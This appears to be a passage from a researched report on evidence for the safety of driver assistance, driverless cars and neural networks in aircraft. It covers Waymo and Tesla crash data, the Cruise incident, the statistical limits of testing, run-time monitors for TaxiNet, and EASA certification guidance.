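Outsiders can check little of this because many of the records are redacted. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation, nearly all of which were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's redacted filing on a fatal crash in Missouri confirmed that driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson,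 2026) described further redacted records. The public cannot tell from these records whether a system that was on caused a crash, failed to prevent it or had no effect on it.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Waymo's own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks for three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. They also divided crashes into eleven types.

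The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 96% below the human benchmark for those with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% below it for those with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

The result depends on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues corrected the human benchmark for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains. Against this benchmark, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

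Correcting for under-reporting can greatly change the estimated reduction in crashes. Suppose police records show two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and one for Waymo, a reduction of 50%. If researchers estimate that a third of the human crashes went unreported, the human rate rises to three and the reduction to 67%. Overestimating the unreported share would exaggerate Waymo's advantage. Crashes that set off an airbag are less likely to go unreported, so the large reduction in such crashes makes the conclusion more convincing.

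Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars that had modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This check does not rely on police reports, but it is not fully independent, because two of Kusano's co-authors had worked on an earlier version of it.

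Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operated. They provide little evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare over the distance studied, or about other cities, driverless trucks or newer software. Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, about three times as many as the 2025 study covers.

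### Waymo and school buses

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a school district in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six more cases in Atlanta. Nobody was hurt, so none of the 25 incidents would count in a comparison of injury crashes.

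Waymo's recall filing, which *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes, explains how this could happen:

1. The car slowed down or stopped for the bus.
2. Its software determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, because Waymo had designed it to avoid doing so.
3. The software decided to move on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

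Waymo wrote that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional. By this account, the fault was in deciding what to do, not in sensing the bus. It is unclear from the quoted explanation whether a neural network or a hand-written rule made that decision. NHTSA has not confirmed Waymo's explanation.

The fix may have been incomplete. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall the following month, covering just over 3,000 vehicles. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (News, 2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after the update. NHTSA will use the query to examine why.

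Waymo replied that its cars have improved significantly and have received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without being cited. To measure the improvement, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed illegally.

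This was Waymo's fourth recall in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The earlier ones followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains across roads. The NTSB is separately investigating the school bus incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

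### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

The human driver caused the first collision and fled. Cruise's software then made her injuries worse by moving the car when it should have stayed where it was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. The recall did not establish whether the misclassification came from a learned component.

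Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation later that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. An accurate network would not have prevented the false report, which is a reason to be cautious about any safety record that depends on companies reporting their own crashes.

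### Gaps in the crash data

US crash data on these systems depend on reports from the companies. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The rules cover more crashes for driverless cars than for driver assistance, so a company with driverless cars may have to report a minor scrape that Tesla could leave out for a car using FSD.

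NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They also have five days to report serious crashes instead of one. A drop in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

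Companies' crash reports do not have to include the miles driven with each system, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without that mileage. NHTSA itself had to ask Tesla for its FSD mileage in December 2025 and again in July 2026. Tesla also told investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

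*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the share of crashes that belongs to each type, so it doesn't need mileage. Suppose 30 out of 100 crashes by human drivers happen at intersections, compared with 6 out of 100 by driverless cars. These shares alone can't show whether the driverless cars are much better at intersections, or equally good there and much worse everywhere else.

Software also changes during a study. Suppose a company drives 40 million miles with a version that crashes once every million miles, then 10 million miles with a version that crashes twice as often. It will have had 60 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.2 per million, although the cars now on the road crash at a rate of 2 per million. Waymo's recall covered software releases from August to November 2025, months after the data in Kusano and colleagues' study ended. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars with FSD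 had the updated visibility monitor, and it has asked Tesla which version each car was running when it crashed.

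## How can a network be used safely if it cannot be proved correct?

Formal verification works for small networks with a few numerical inputs, but not yet for a network that processes camera images of a runway or road. Developers can instead test such a network until they know how often it fails, or surround it with simpler equipment that keeps the vehicle safe when the network makes a mistake. Testing can be enough for modest reliability targets, but it cannot realistically show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Proposals for the most critical uses therefore depend on the surrounding equipment, an approach called run-time assurance.

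### How much failure-free testing proves

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn) if λ is small. If this chance is below 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can rule out that rate at 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate the tester cannot rule out is therefore

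λ = 3/n.

For example, 1,000 hours without a failure support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The rule is approximate but works even for small numbers. For the X-62A's 21 flights, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 14% per flight, compared with an exact figure of 13%.

To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

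In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software. They considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

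Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the record of bugs found so far to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

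Road vehicles have a less extreme target. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A large fleet such as Waymo's can cover this distance much sooner, but its software will probably change in that time.

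### Ways to get more from testing

The simplest reply to Butler and Finelli is that many systems do not need such a low failure rate. A target of one failure in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 aircraft could complete in a year. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that engineers who merely follow a standard that does not require a figure may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This is compatible with Littlewood's view, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

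Engineers can also combine tests with prior evidence, such as the record of a similar system. Suppose they are 90% sure that a system meets the one-in-a-billion target, but think there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. After 30,000 hours without a failure, the chance of that flaw falls to about half a percent. But the same test would be very unlikely to reveal a flaw that causes a failure only every 10 million hours or so, so confidence that no such flaw exists would have to come almost entirely from the prior evidence.

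Accelerated testing helps if a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach the target after an average of 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives about ten or more inputs a second, which raises the average to more than a million years.

Developers today could run a million simulated aircraft at once and collect 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulator must include every important condition, about as often as it occurs in reality. If it left out a condition that arises once in 10 million hours and always makes the network fail, the true failure rate would be at least 100 times the target. PilotNet's engineers discovered only on the road that their network had been exploiting distortions in the simulator.

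Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of conditions, and that statistical tools then be used to check whether a network meets it. One of these tools, gRoMA, averages results from many sampled inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. About 15,000 samples are enough to be 95% sure that the true average is no more than one percentage point above the estimate. A margin of one in a billion requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples. The proposal would make regulators state what risk they accept, but very low failure rates would still be hard to demonstrate.

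### Run-time assurance

With run-time assurance, engineers accept that the network may fail and try to prevent the failure from causing harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe. It has three parts:

1. An advanced controller, such as one that uses a neural network, operates the system in normal conditions. Nobody has to prove it correct.
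2. A safe controller can take over. It may be slower or less efficient, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
3. A decision module monitors the system. It switches to the safe controller when necessary and can switch back afterwards.

The decision module has to keep the system inside a safe region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. A car 50 metres from a wall may be inside this region at 30 km/h and outside it at 150 km/h. The module must therefore act before an accident becomes unavoidable.

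The standards body ASTM International covers this approach in F3269, a standard practice for safely limiting the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft with "complex functions". In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace treats a neural network as one such function. He writes that the aim is for the FAA to accept monitors built to this standard as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This would greatly help developers of neural networks, who often retrain them.

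Cofer's team later applied the idea to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a monitor that predicted the paths that would result from a network's plan and from a backup planner's, then chose between them. The demonstrations included an intentionally defective network, but formal analysis had also found an unintended defect in a Boeing collision avoidance network, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

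### When to switch

A monitor's decision depends on speed, direction and reaction time. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second and will leave the runway if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) gives these two figures, and the ones that follow are invented. The aircraft is heading 30 degrees away from the centreline. The monitor and brakes take 1 second to respond, the brakes then slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position may be wrong by 1 metre.

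1. The aircraft travels 5 metres before the brakes start to work.
2. It travels another 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres while braking, which makes 11.25 metres altogether.
3. At an angle of 30 degrees, half of this distance is sideways, so the aircraft moves about 5.6 metres closer to the edge.
4. The monitor must therefore switch before its estimate of the distance from the centreline exceeds 10 − 5.6 − 1 = 3.4 metres.

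If the aircraft were 30 degrees off course, the monitor would have to stop it 3.4 metres from the centreline, but at 5 degrees it could wait until 8 metres. A fixed limit of 8 metres would be too late at 30 degrees, and a fixed limit of 3.4 metres would cause needless stops at 5 degrees. Halving the speed at 30 degrees would raise the limit to about 7 metres, so slowing down can give the network time to recover without an immediate stop.

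The calculation assumes the aircraft continues in a straight line. A faulty network could turn it further towards the edge during the 1-second delay, so the monitor would have to switch earlier to allow for this.

### How TaxiNet fails

Boeing developed TaxiNet as an experiment for a DARPA research programme. The network uses images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. An ordinary controller uses both numbers to steer.

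Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system in a flight simulator. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It passed 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

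TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where the markings were missing at an intersection with another runway. It did badly on bright, clear afternoons too. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. They also ruled out the controller as the cause of the failures, because the aircraft passed every run it had failed once they replaced the network's estimates with the true values.

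They then retrained the network:

| Version of TaxiNet | Passed | Left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained on more images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the two before it on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". Even if no run had left the runway, 4,000 runs could only have supported a claim that the failure rate was below about 0.075% per run.

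Chakraborty and colleagues looked for failures by working backwards from the edge of the runway to find every starting position from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. They used another neural network to approximate this set, which is called a backward reachable tube. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days for simulating a million runs, but the result is not a proof because the set is approximate.

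Unexpectedly, TaxiNet left the runway from one position in the morning but not at night, because in daylight it mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. From another, it failed only at night, when it could not detect the centreline. An earlier study, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), found that the camera network caused most of its additional failures near the edges of the runway, where there is the least room to recover.

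In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated the probability of failure by replacing the camera and network with a table of how often the network made each mistake. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 67.5% of images correctly but reported a heading to the left for 30.4%. A program then used these probabilities to calculate how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn too far over a series of steering decisions.

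This method works for networks of any size, but it assumes that the 11,108 test images are representative and that each image is drawn independently. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes one error will probably still be there in the next image, so errors in the same direction may follow one another more often than the calculation predicts.

### What monitors achieved

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard that checked the activity of the network's neurons for patterns associated with large errors. If an image failed the check, the system took another image. After too many failures in a row, it stopped relying on the network. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and among these the network's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70.0% to 76.0% for heading. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell.

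However, in the published counts, the guard accepted about three-quarters of the images where the network got the position wrong, and about two-thirds of those where it got the heading wrong. Some of these mistakes were probably harmless, because the analysis sorted positions and headings into a few broad classes, and a small error near a boundary could count as a wrong answer. Still, this guard would be too weak as the only protection.

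Torfah and colleagues trained a monitor on 500 simulated runs to predict whether TaxiNet would soon stray too far from the centreline. Their first version used the weather, the time of day and the starting position as inputs. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when shadows were a problem, but the aircraft still left the runway in many runs. Long black skid marks covered the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers, and the monitor's inputs did not include them.

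A second version received this information and switched to a simulated human driver after the aircraft had been on skid marks for ten time steps. The driver steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet resumed control after the marks ended. This shows that a monitor can prevent a known kind of failure, but it may miss one its designers haven't considered. In service, the monitor would need a reliable source of information about skid marks other than the camera.

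Cofer's team used more conventional monitors for TaxiNet. The preferred monitor calculated the aircraft's position from GPS measurements of its velocity. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, the system could use a conventional image-processing program to find the centreline, or inertial sensors that measured acceleration. Depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop, the system commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt. In one demonstration, a network trained only on morning images drove the aircraft at 4 pm, and the monitor intervened to keep it safe. The engineers had verified the software that selected the monitor and issued the commands, which would be much harder with the network itself.

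### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many proposed monitors try to detect out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, by scoring how unusual each input is. The score may be the input's distance from the training examples, the error when an autoencoder reconstructs it, or the disagreement between several networks. As in engine fault detection, engineers can set the threshold using familiar inputs kept out of training. This controls the false alarm rate, but not how many dangerous inputs the monitor will miss.

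A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input. TaxiNet performed about as well under overcast skies as under clear ones, although the images looked different. But it failed on well-lit runway markings, which are not unusual.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a detector to predict failures instead of unfamiliarity. They labelled each image according to whether TaxiNet would eventually drive off the runway from that position. To choose the threshold, they used a method called conformal prediction:

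1. Collect new images that lead to failure, and record the probability of failure that the detector gives each one.
2. Put these probabilities in order and choose a threshold that about 99.5% of them reach. With 1,000 images, this is the fifth-lowest probability.
3. In use, raise an alarm for any image that reaches the threshold.

If later images come from the same source, the detector should catch at least 99.5% of failures on average. The threshold turned out to be only 1.9%, so an image that was probably safe could still trigger an alarm. In tests with evening images from five runways, two of which were missing from the training data, the results were:

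| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold from conformal prediction | Threshold reset with images from the test conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures missed, average | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Failures missed at Newark, clear sky | 4.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy, average | 94.3% | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy at San Francisco, clear sky | 84.8% | 72.3% | 67.0% |

At Newark, one of the two new runways, the detector's miss rate was almost four times the intended 0.5%. At San Francisco, the other, it missed very few failures, but more than a quarter of its results were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. The method's guarantee does not apply to new runways, which is a serious limitation for a monitor meant to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Resetting the threshold helped, but an operator would need labelled images from each new runway before relying on the detector there.

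These miss rates are also far too high for the detector to be the only protection. If a network created a dangerous situation every 1,000 hours and a monitor missed 0.8% of them, a failure would get through about every 125,000 hours, which is 8,000 times the target rate of one per billion hours. To meet the target, the monitor and backup together could fail in no more than one in a million dangerous situations, and testers would need to observe 3 million such situations without a failure to demonstrate this.

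A newer approach is to have the network estimate its own error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that finds features in a camera image and gives an uncertainty σ for each. For an error e, its training penalty is, apart from a constant,

ln σ + e²/(2σ²).

If the error is 3 pixels, an uncertainty estimate of 1 pixel gives a penalty of 4.5 points, and an estimate of 10 pixels gives about 2.3. The penalty is lowest, at 1.6 points, when the estimate is 3 pixels, so training favors realistic estimates.

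The landing system then adapts a check from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree on one position. Similarly, the landing system can detect when one corner of the runway doesn't fit the position suggested by the others. But such a check can miss errors that agree with one another. If a network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, all the corners might still fit together.

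### Why two networks may be little better than one

Another common proposal is to use two networks and assume that they will rarely fail together. If each fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

p × (probability that the second fails when the first has failed).

If two networks each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail at once is p² only if they fail independently. With p = 1 in 100,000, that would be 1 in 10 billion. But if the second network failed in just 1% of the cases where the first did, the probability would be 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher.

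The independence assumption has already failed for conventional software. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but several failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't easily rule out such joint failures in very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once every 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

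TaxiNet provides some evidence that neural networks have the same problem. Fremont and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version they had trained themselves with Boeing's settings and got qualitatively the same results. They also trained two networks on separate sets of images from the same range of conditions, and both did worst around the runway intersection. If these networks had voted on where the centreline was, they could have agreed on a wrong answer. Fremont and colleagues did not measure how often the networks failed on the same image, so the probability of a joint failure is unknown.

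A camera network and a GPS monitor are a better combination, because a shadow does not affect GPS. They could still fail together if both relied on the same incorrect runway map. When the two channels disagree, the system cannot determine which is right, but it can slow down or stop.

### When run-time assurance fails

The approach depends on having a safe backup. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although stopping on a runway may put it in the way of another aircraft. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and if a camera network is guiding it to land in fog, a backup that also needs to see the runway will not help. A Safety Net cannot be used instead, because it needs a complete table of correct answers. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup easier to verify than the network.

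The monitor also needs information that the network's failure does not affect. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet might work better without the camera images or the network's output. One of Cofer's monitors looks for the centreline in camera images, so skid marks or a dirty lens could cause errors in both the monitor and the network. This monitor is a useful substitute when GPS is unavailable, but it adds less protection than a separate sensor.

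Even a correct alarm can come too late for the backup to make the system safe. Torfah and colleagues' monitor predicted failures five time steps ahead, and they recommend basing this period on how long the backup needs. Predictions further ahead are usually less certain, which leads to more false alarms or missed failures. Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because people start to ignore the alarms.

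Timing is hardest when the backup is a person. In the taxiing example, suppose a pilot must notice the alarm and brake, so braking starts after 3 seconds instead of 1. The aircraft would then travel 21 metres before stopping and move almost 11 metres sideways. It would leave the runway even if the alarm sounded with the aircraft exactly on the centreline.

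## What do aviation authorities require before a neural network may fly?

Whether or not a neural network has a monitor, its developer has to convince an aviation authority that the whole system is safe enough. EASA and the FAA are adapting the detailed procedure for this, which was written for conventional software and electronics. As of September 2026, EASA had guidance and a proposal but no final rules for neural networks, and the FAA had chosen to set requirements project by project. Both are starting with frozen networks in less critical roles.

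### The existing chain of evidence

The conventional procedure has four parts:

1. In the safety assessment, engineers list what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft and how serious the effect would be. The answer determines the DAL.
2. In system development, they turn the aircraft's functions into requirements for each system, and then for each item of software and hardware. SAE International's guideline ARP4754B covers this work.
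3. For software, they follow DO-178C, which asks them to trace each requirement to code and test it. At DAL C the tests have to run every statement in the code. At DAL B they also have to take every branch, and at DAL A engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.
4. For complex electronics, such as programmable chips, they follow DO-254, which asks for comparable evidence.

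For a conventional system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, the safety assessment might class a missing warning as a major failure condition, which leads to DAL C. Under ARP4754B, engineers then write a requirement to warn the crew if another aircraft's transponder signals show that it is on a collision course. A programmer implements the requirement under DO-178C.

These guidelines are accepted ways of complying with the law, but they are not law. The main rules for large aeroplanes in Europe are CS 25.1301 and CS 25.1309. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) lists both among the requirements that development assurance helps meet.

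### Where learned models do not fit

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), assesses whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises that report's concerns and adds others. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which are likely to apply for certification themselves.

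| Conventional step | Problem with a learned model |
| --- | --- |
| Write down the required behaviour | The training data define much of it |
| Trace requirements to the design | Nobody can match a requirement to individual weights |
| Measure how much of the code the tests run | One test can exercise the whole network |
| Look for unintended behaviour | Gaps in the data can cause it without leaving any sign in the code |
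| Combine the parts in a safety assessment | The network's performance is a statistical estimate, which engineers must combine with conventional, deterministic parts |
| Install the software on the aircraft | Engineers train the network on powerful computers and run it on a smaller one, which may give different results |

Aviation authorities keep most of their existing procedure for neural networks. A network runs as software on a chip, so DO-178C still applies to the code around the weights, and DO-254 to the electronics. The existing procedure doesn't cover the step between the system's requirements and that code, where engineers now collect data and train a model instead of writing a design.

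### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Aerospace Testing International reports that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of neural networks for aircraft, turned this into a W by adding steps that check the learning. EASA calls the resulting evidence learning assurance.

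Daedalean's PilotEye is a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. It can detect a Cessna 172, a common light aeroplane, from 2 miles away, according to Aerospace Testing International. Suppose a system like this had to detect one at that distance in at least 99% of encounters. The 99% and any figures below without a source are invented, but the steps follow EASA's process as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it.

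1. **Requirements and ODD.** Engineers first have to justify the numbers. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots would collide about 26 seconds after coming within 2 miles, and the pilots need some of that time to react. If an aircraft meets another on a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours, and the safety assessment allows one missed warning every 100,000 hours, the network may miss 1 encounter in 100. The ODD might specify daylight, at least 5 miles of visibility, and certain types of aircraft and terrain. The evidence due is the requirement, the ODD, the reasoning behind them, and a record that reviewers have checked all three.

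2. **Data.** Daedalean collected 1.2 million images from 7,000 encounters between aircraft, according to Aerospace Testing International. That is an average of 171 similar images per encounter, so engineers should keep each encounter entirely in the training, validation or test set. If the ODD contains 5 backgrounds, 4 kinds of light, 4 types of aircraft and 5 ranges of distance, there are 400 combinations, with fewer than 18 encounters for each on average. The applicant has to show where the data came from, that the labels are correct, and that no important combination is missing.

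3. **Training.** Engineers record the network's structure, the training settings and software, and how they will measure performance. An auditor must be able to work out exactly which data and settings produced a given set of weights. Applicants who want to rely on the training software as evidence have to qualify it, meaning show that it is trustworthy for that purpose. EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible and check the finished network instead.

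4. **Model verification.** Engineers run the network on encounters they have not used before. If it misses no more than 4 out of 1,000, they can claim a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Five misses would be too many, even though the measured rate would be 99.5%. They also have to look for weak spots. If 50 of the encounters took place over snow and all 4 misses were among them, the network detected only 92% of aircraft over snow. The evidence includes these results, tests with noise and other small changes to the images, and an explanation of the failures that developers and auditors can understand.

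5. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the trained network for the aircraft's computer, for example by rounding its weights or shrinking the images. A Cessna 172 has a wingspan of 11 metres, so at 2 miles it covers about 0.2 degrees. PilotEye's forward camera sees 60 degrees, and if its image were 4,000 pixels wide, the Cessna would be about 13 pixels across. Halving the width of the image would leave 6 or 7. The applicant has to document each change and show that it does not make the network worse.

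6. **Verification on the target hardware.** Engineers repeat the tests on the computer that will fly, compare its outputs with those of the trained model, and measure how long it takes. At the closing speed above, a delay of half a second costs 62 metres. They then test the complete system against the original 2-mile requirement. In Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, an engineer describes testing requirements in hundreds of scenarios, with real and simulated video. The evidence due is a set of results for each requirement, together with the usual DO-178C and DO-254 records.

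A later change to the computer would require analyzing which steps to repeat. Retraining would be a larger change, because it produces different weights.

### Generalisation bounds

A good score on the training images may mean only that the network has memorised them. EASA therefore asks for "generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse the network may do on new data, with a stated level of confidence. A standard formula puts the gap between the error rate on the training data and the true error rate at no more than

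√[(ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)],

where n is the number of independent training examples, N is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A larger N loosens the bound, because with more networks to choose from, it is more likely that one of them fits the training data by luck.

This formula is almost useless for a large network. One with a million weights, each stored as one of 256 values, has N = 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so ln N is about 5.5 million. Even if all 1.2 million of Daedalean's images were independent, the bound would be about 152 percentage points, which rules out nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to 1 percentage point would take about 28 billion independent examples.

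Mathematicians have derived tighter bounds that take account of the data or the way the network was trained. An applicant can also avoid N altogether by testing on new data, as in the fourth step above, since the network is already fixed by then and cannot have adapted to the test. Both approaches assume that flights in service will resemble the data. If no test encounter took place over snow, neither says anything about snow. (A Safety Net does not need such a bound, because engineers have checked every input it can receive.)

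EASA sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. In its 2024 guidance, EASA planned to use the results to complete its list of acceptable ways to meet its objectives. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists generalisation, data completeness and model robustness as MLEAP's subjects and calls them central to making AI assurance practicable. The paper does not specify a bound for applicants to use, so an applicant would still have to agree on a method with EASA.

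### What is guidance and what is law

EASA has published several documents on AI, and none of them is yet a binding rule for neural networks:

| Document | Date | Status in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses |
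| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance. Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second regulatory proposal | Not yet published | Announced |

Issue 2 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). EASA warns that this guidance is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which sets out how a particular applicant should deal with a novel issue, or use it as the basis for a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that the existing rules did not anticipate.

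The proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be far away or absent. According to EASA (2026), Issue 3 also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge.

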